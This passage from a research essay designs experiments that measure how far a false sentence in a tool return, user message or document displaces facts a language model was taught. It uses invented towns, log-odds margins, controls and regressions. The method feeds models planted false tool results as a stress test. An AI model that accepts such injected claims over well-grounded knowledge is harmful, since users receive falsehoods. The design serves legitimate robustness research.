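The experimenters add neutral sentences about the towns and rivers until every name appears equally often, so that a familiar name isn't mistaken for a well-learned fact. Only the number of sentences linking Velmora to the Tasken varies. The false answer is another river, the Orlind, which is just as common in the training text but is never linked to a town. The training text therefore gives the model equally little information about every false answer, unlike in the experiments on capitals.

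Later training can damage facts learned earlier, so the last mention of each fact should come at about the same point in training. The experimenters should also mix in ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues used an equal number of web documents, partly because their models otherwise tended to bring up the taught claim when answering unrelated questions.

### Measuring each margin

After training, the experimenters ask about every town without a tool and calculate

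M = ln [P(true river) / P(false river)]

Here M is the margin and P is the probability of the whole name, averaged over several wordings of the question. If the two rivers share all the probability, a fact with a probability of 60% has a margin of 0.4, one at 90% has 2.2, one at 99% has 4.6 and one at 99.9% has 6.9. No fact has to pass a test to stay in the experiment.

The average needs many wordings because random error in M would make margins look less important than they are. Measuring M again with different wordings shows how large that error is.

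The losses that Paturi and colleagues found suggest that the margin may also change once a tool is available. The experimenters should therefore measure it again in a separate copy of the conversation, just before the false sentence arrives, much as Liu, Song and colleagues did in *ToolGate*.

### The same sentence in four places

The false sentence is always "Velmora lies on the Orlind." It can arrive in four ways:

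- as a real tool return, after the model has written the call itself
- as a scripted tool return, where the experimenters have written both the call and the return into the conversation
- as a message from the user
- as a document block

Comparing real and scripted tool results shows whether a model gives more weight to a result it requested. In the real condition, the experimenters require exactly one call and return the same sentence whatever the query, so every model receives the false claim once for each town.

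To isolate the effect of the channel, every conversation has a tool return, an extra user message and a document block. One of them contains the false sentence, and the other two contain sentences of similar length on unrelated subjects. This keeps the available tools, instructions and number of turns the same in every conversation. The order of the three varies, because the tool return might otherwise have more influence just from being closest to the model's answer. The conversations with a false user message or document use scripted calls, so the fairest comparison for them is the scripted return.

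Half of the false sentences have a source label, such as "Source: National Gazetteer." The rest have a record number of the same length, with nothing about the source. In half of the conversations, the model answers the question about Velmora before it sees the false sentence. In the other half, it answers an unrelated question at that point, to keep the number of turns equal. In Jeripity Venkata's test of prior commitment, the user's message announced that a new source disagreed, but no message does so here.

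If the model gives the wrong river in its first answer, the experimenters analyse that conversation separately, because the model has committed itself to something other than the fact. Four channels, two labels and two levels of commitment make 16 conditions. With 800 facts, that is 12,800 conversations for each trained copy and 102,400 for all eight.

### Controls

| Control | What it measures |
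|---|---|
| A correct return | Whether the model reads and uses tool results |
| An irrelevant return | Losses caused by extra text that names no river |
| An empty return | Losses caused by a tool call that finds nothing |
| The no-tool question, repeated | Changes in the answer that happen by chance |
| Towns taught without a river | The push when the model has no fact to defend |

Without the correct return, a model that ignores all tools would look as if it knew every fact firmly. Repeating the question without a tool keeps a lucky answer from being mistaken for knowledge. If a model gives the false river in 30% of repeated no-tool attempts and 35% of attempts after a false return, the false return has had very little effect.

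Experimenters can measure the push directly with the towns that have no river. The model has no reason to prefer either river, so its margin should be close to zero, and its log-odds after the false sentence are then almost entirely due to that sentence. If the false answer's probability rises from 50% to 99.9% for these towns, its odds have risen by a factor of about 1,000. A firmly learned fact would then need a margin of about 6.9, the natural log of 1,000, for the true answer to be as probable as the false one after the false sentence.

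### The regression

Let Y be the log-odds of the false river against the true one after the false sentence arrives. The basic comparison is between a scripted tool return and a user message:

Y = a + bM + cT + dL + eK + fMT + gML + hMK + iTL + jTK + kLK + fact + run

M is the margin minus its average over all facts. T is 1 for a tool return and 0 for a user message, L is 1 when the sentence has a source label, and K is 1 when the model has already answered. The regression estimates the numbers a to k. Further terms of the same kind cover real tool returns and documents.

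The terms that multiply two variables are interactions. The coefficient f, for example, shows whether the effect of a tool return changes with the margin. A regression without interactions assumes that this effect is the same at every margin. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) uses a regression without interactions to study conflicts over word meanings in translation. It predicts 54,000 responses from the context, the framing of the prompt and the frequency of the words, so it can estimate the average effect of framing but not whether framing matters more for rare words.

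The last two terms give each fact and each trained copy its own starting level. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does the same for test items and for 72 separately trained models, since answers from one model aren't independent. Without the term for the copy, a quirk of one training run could look like a result backed by thousands of conversations.

If the experimenters can't read probabilities, they can sample answers and fit a logistic regression with the same right-hand side, in which the chance of the false answer is 1/(1 + e^−Y). They should sample at the model's ordinary level of randomness. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a fact with a probability of 60% is indistinguishable from one at 99.9% until the false result changes the answer. Refusals and answers that are neither the true one nor the false one need their own category, because neither equation covers them.

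The explanations predict the following coefficients.

| Coefficient | Strength only | Presentation only | Both, acting separately | Presentation mostly for weak facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (margin) | −1 | 0 | −1 | Negative |
| c and d (tool return, label) | 0 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| e (already answered) | 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| f and g (margin with tool return or label) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Negative |
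| h (margin with an earlier answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |

The margin-and-push formula gives a value of −1 if every fact receives the same push, because each extra unit of margin then lowers the final log-odds of the false answer by one unit. A value between −1 and 0 would mean that firmer facts receive a stronger push, which cancels part of their advantage, and a value below −1 would mean that they receive a weaker push, which adds to it.

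An intermediate value is plausible because low exposure may reduce the push as well as the margin, as it seemed to do in the puzzle experiment. The experimenters should therefore also run the regression with exposure count and type of wording as extra terms. If facts with equal margins still differ in resistance depending on how often or in how many wordings the model saw them, the margin doesn't capture everything that training contributes.

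Jeripity Venkata's theory is that learning strength matters mainly once the model's own answer is competing with the text. If so, b should be close to 0 and h clearly negative. If a lone sentence influences the model so strongly that differences in learning don't show, b should be close to −1 even without an earlier answer, and h close to 0. We can distinguish these two possibilities using log-odds, but not using percentages near 100%.

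The other three coefficients show how the parts of the presentation combine. For instance, a negative i would mean that a source label adds less to a tool return than to a user message, perhaps because the model already treats the tool as an authority.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the model gives a weak fact correctly 90% of the time and a firm fact correctly 99% of the time, and the false river has all the remaining probability. The odds of the true answer are then 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. The table shows how often the model gives the false answer in three imaginary experiments when there is no source label or earlier answer.

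| Outcome | Weak fact, user message | Weak fact, tool return | Firm fact, user message | Firm fact, tool return | Average for tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 77% | 77% | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Presentation only | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Presentation mostly for weak facts | 36% | 91% | 5% | 9% | 50% |

In the strength-only experiment, every false sentence multiplies the odds of the false answer by 30, whatever its channel. The final odds of the false answer are then 30 to 9 for the weak fact and 30 to 99 for the firm one. In the presentation-only experiment, the channel alone sets the final odds, so they are the same for both facts. In the third experiment, a user message multiplies the odds by 5 for both facts, while a tool return multiplies them by 90 for the weak fact and by 10 for the firm one.

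A study that reported only the override rate for tool returns would find 50% in all three cases. Its accuracy figure would also be 50%, with no sign of whether better training on facts or a different way of presenting results would help more. The regression gives three different answers:

- Strength only: b = −1, c = 0, f = 0
- Presentation only: b = 0, c = 2.2, f = 0
- Presentation mostly for weak facts: b = −1, c = 1.8, f = −0.9

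Accuracy can mislead even in a study that tests both weak and firm facts, using both user messages and tool returns. Suppose a user message leaves the odds of the false answer unchanged and a tool return multiplies them by 10. With the tool return, false answers rise from 10% to 53% for the weak fact, but only from 1% to 9% for the firm one. Judging by accuracy, the tool would seem to matter mainly for weak facts, although it changes the odds by the same factor for both.

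If the sentence itself is 20 times as forceful in both channels, moving it from the user message to the tool return raises false answers from 69% to 96% for the weak fact and from 17% to 67% for the firm one. The tool now seems to matter mainly for firm facts. Yet with or without the added force, the odds of a false answer are exactly ten times as high with the tool return as with the user message, for both facts. The regression would therefore give c = 2.3 and f = 0 each time. The interaction appears only in the percentages, because the same change in odds shifts a percentage less near 0% or 100% than in between.

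### A cheaper version for closed models

Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders train on invented facts at controlled exposures, but researchers can still run much of the experiment through an API. They would choose about 300 real facts of a few kinds, such as the birthplaces of scientists, and ask each question 50 times with no tool. From the counts they can estimate a margin:

M ≈ ln [(true answers + 0.5) / (false answers + 0.5)]

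The added halves prevent division by zero. For each fact, the researchers then present the same false sentence in all 16 conditions. They can define a lookup function that returns whatever they like and write scripted calls to it into the conversation. Each fact appears in every channel, so differences in fame or topic can't explain a difference between channels.

To test strength, researchers should compare facts that have different no-tool probabilities but the same kind of subject and equally plausible false answers. They should also compare famous and obscure facts that have the same no-tool probability. If false tool results still displace the famous facts less often, fame reflects some kind of strength that the no-tool probability misses. The experiment should therefore include page views as a measure of fame. When Jeripity Venkata entered page views and the number of edits to each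 subject's Wikidata record into one regression, only page views predicted resistance.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it can't distinguish between facts that the model almost always gets right. A model that answers correctly 50 times out of 50 gets an estimated margin of 4.6, whether its true probability of answering correctly is 99% or 99.999%. Even a true probability of 94% would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. The neighbour questions that Xu and colleagues used could help to rank these facts, although they also measure the model's broader knowledge of the subject.

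With five repetitions of each condition, the study would need 39,000 calls per model, 15,000 of them for the no-tool questions. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 calls across five models. At that average price, the study would cost roughly $400 per model, though probably more because conversations with tools are longer. Invented towns can still supply the facts that the model was never taught.

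### Limits of taught facts and visible probabilities

A fact that a model learns in brief extra training may not behave like one it learned during its original training. Among the claims that Slocum and colleagues taught, the least secure were those that contradicted basic knowledge, and these also looked different from genuine knowledge in the model's activations. Invented towns contradict nothing the model knows, but the model also knows no related facts about them, as it would for a real town, so the experiment could underestimate how well real knowledge resists a false tool result. Teaching the model related facts about some of the towns would test this, but would require more training runs.

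The training could also make the model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling the difference. If teaching 800 invented facts has the same effect, false sentences may influence the model more in every condition. The experimenters can check this by giving the model false tool results about real facts, such as Laika's flight, before and after the training.

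Training a model from scratch would avoid the mismatch between early and late learning, but a model small enough to train eight times may not use tools well. Adding the invented facts during the later part of a larger model's original training would be a compromise, but only a developer with a large budget could do it.

Visible probabilities are also of limited use with a reasoning model, which may write hundreds of words before it answers and by then often gives one river a probability close to 1. The log-odds at that point don't show how close the decision was. The experimenters would have to sample many complete responses and count the answers, which brings back the problem of rates near 0% and 100%. A weaker false sentence, such as "Velmora may lie on the Orlind," could move the rates away from those extremes.

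Even a clear presentation effect could be reasonable if the tool is more reliable than the user. To check, the experimenters could state each source's past accuracy, as Shapira and colleagues did, and compare how much the source's statement multiplies the model's odds with the factor that this accuracy justifies. With only two possible rivers, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a factor of 9. If its false sentence multiplies the odds of the wrong river by 200, the effect is about 22 times as large as the source's accuracy justifies.
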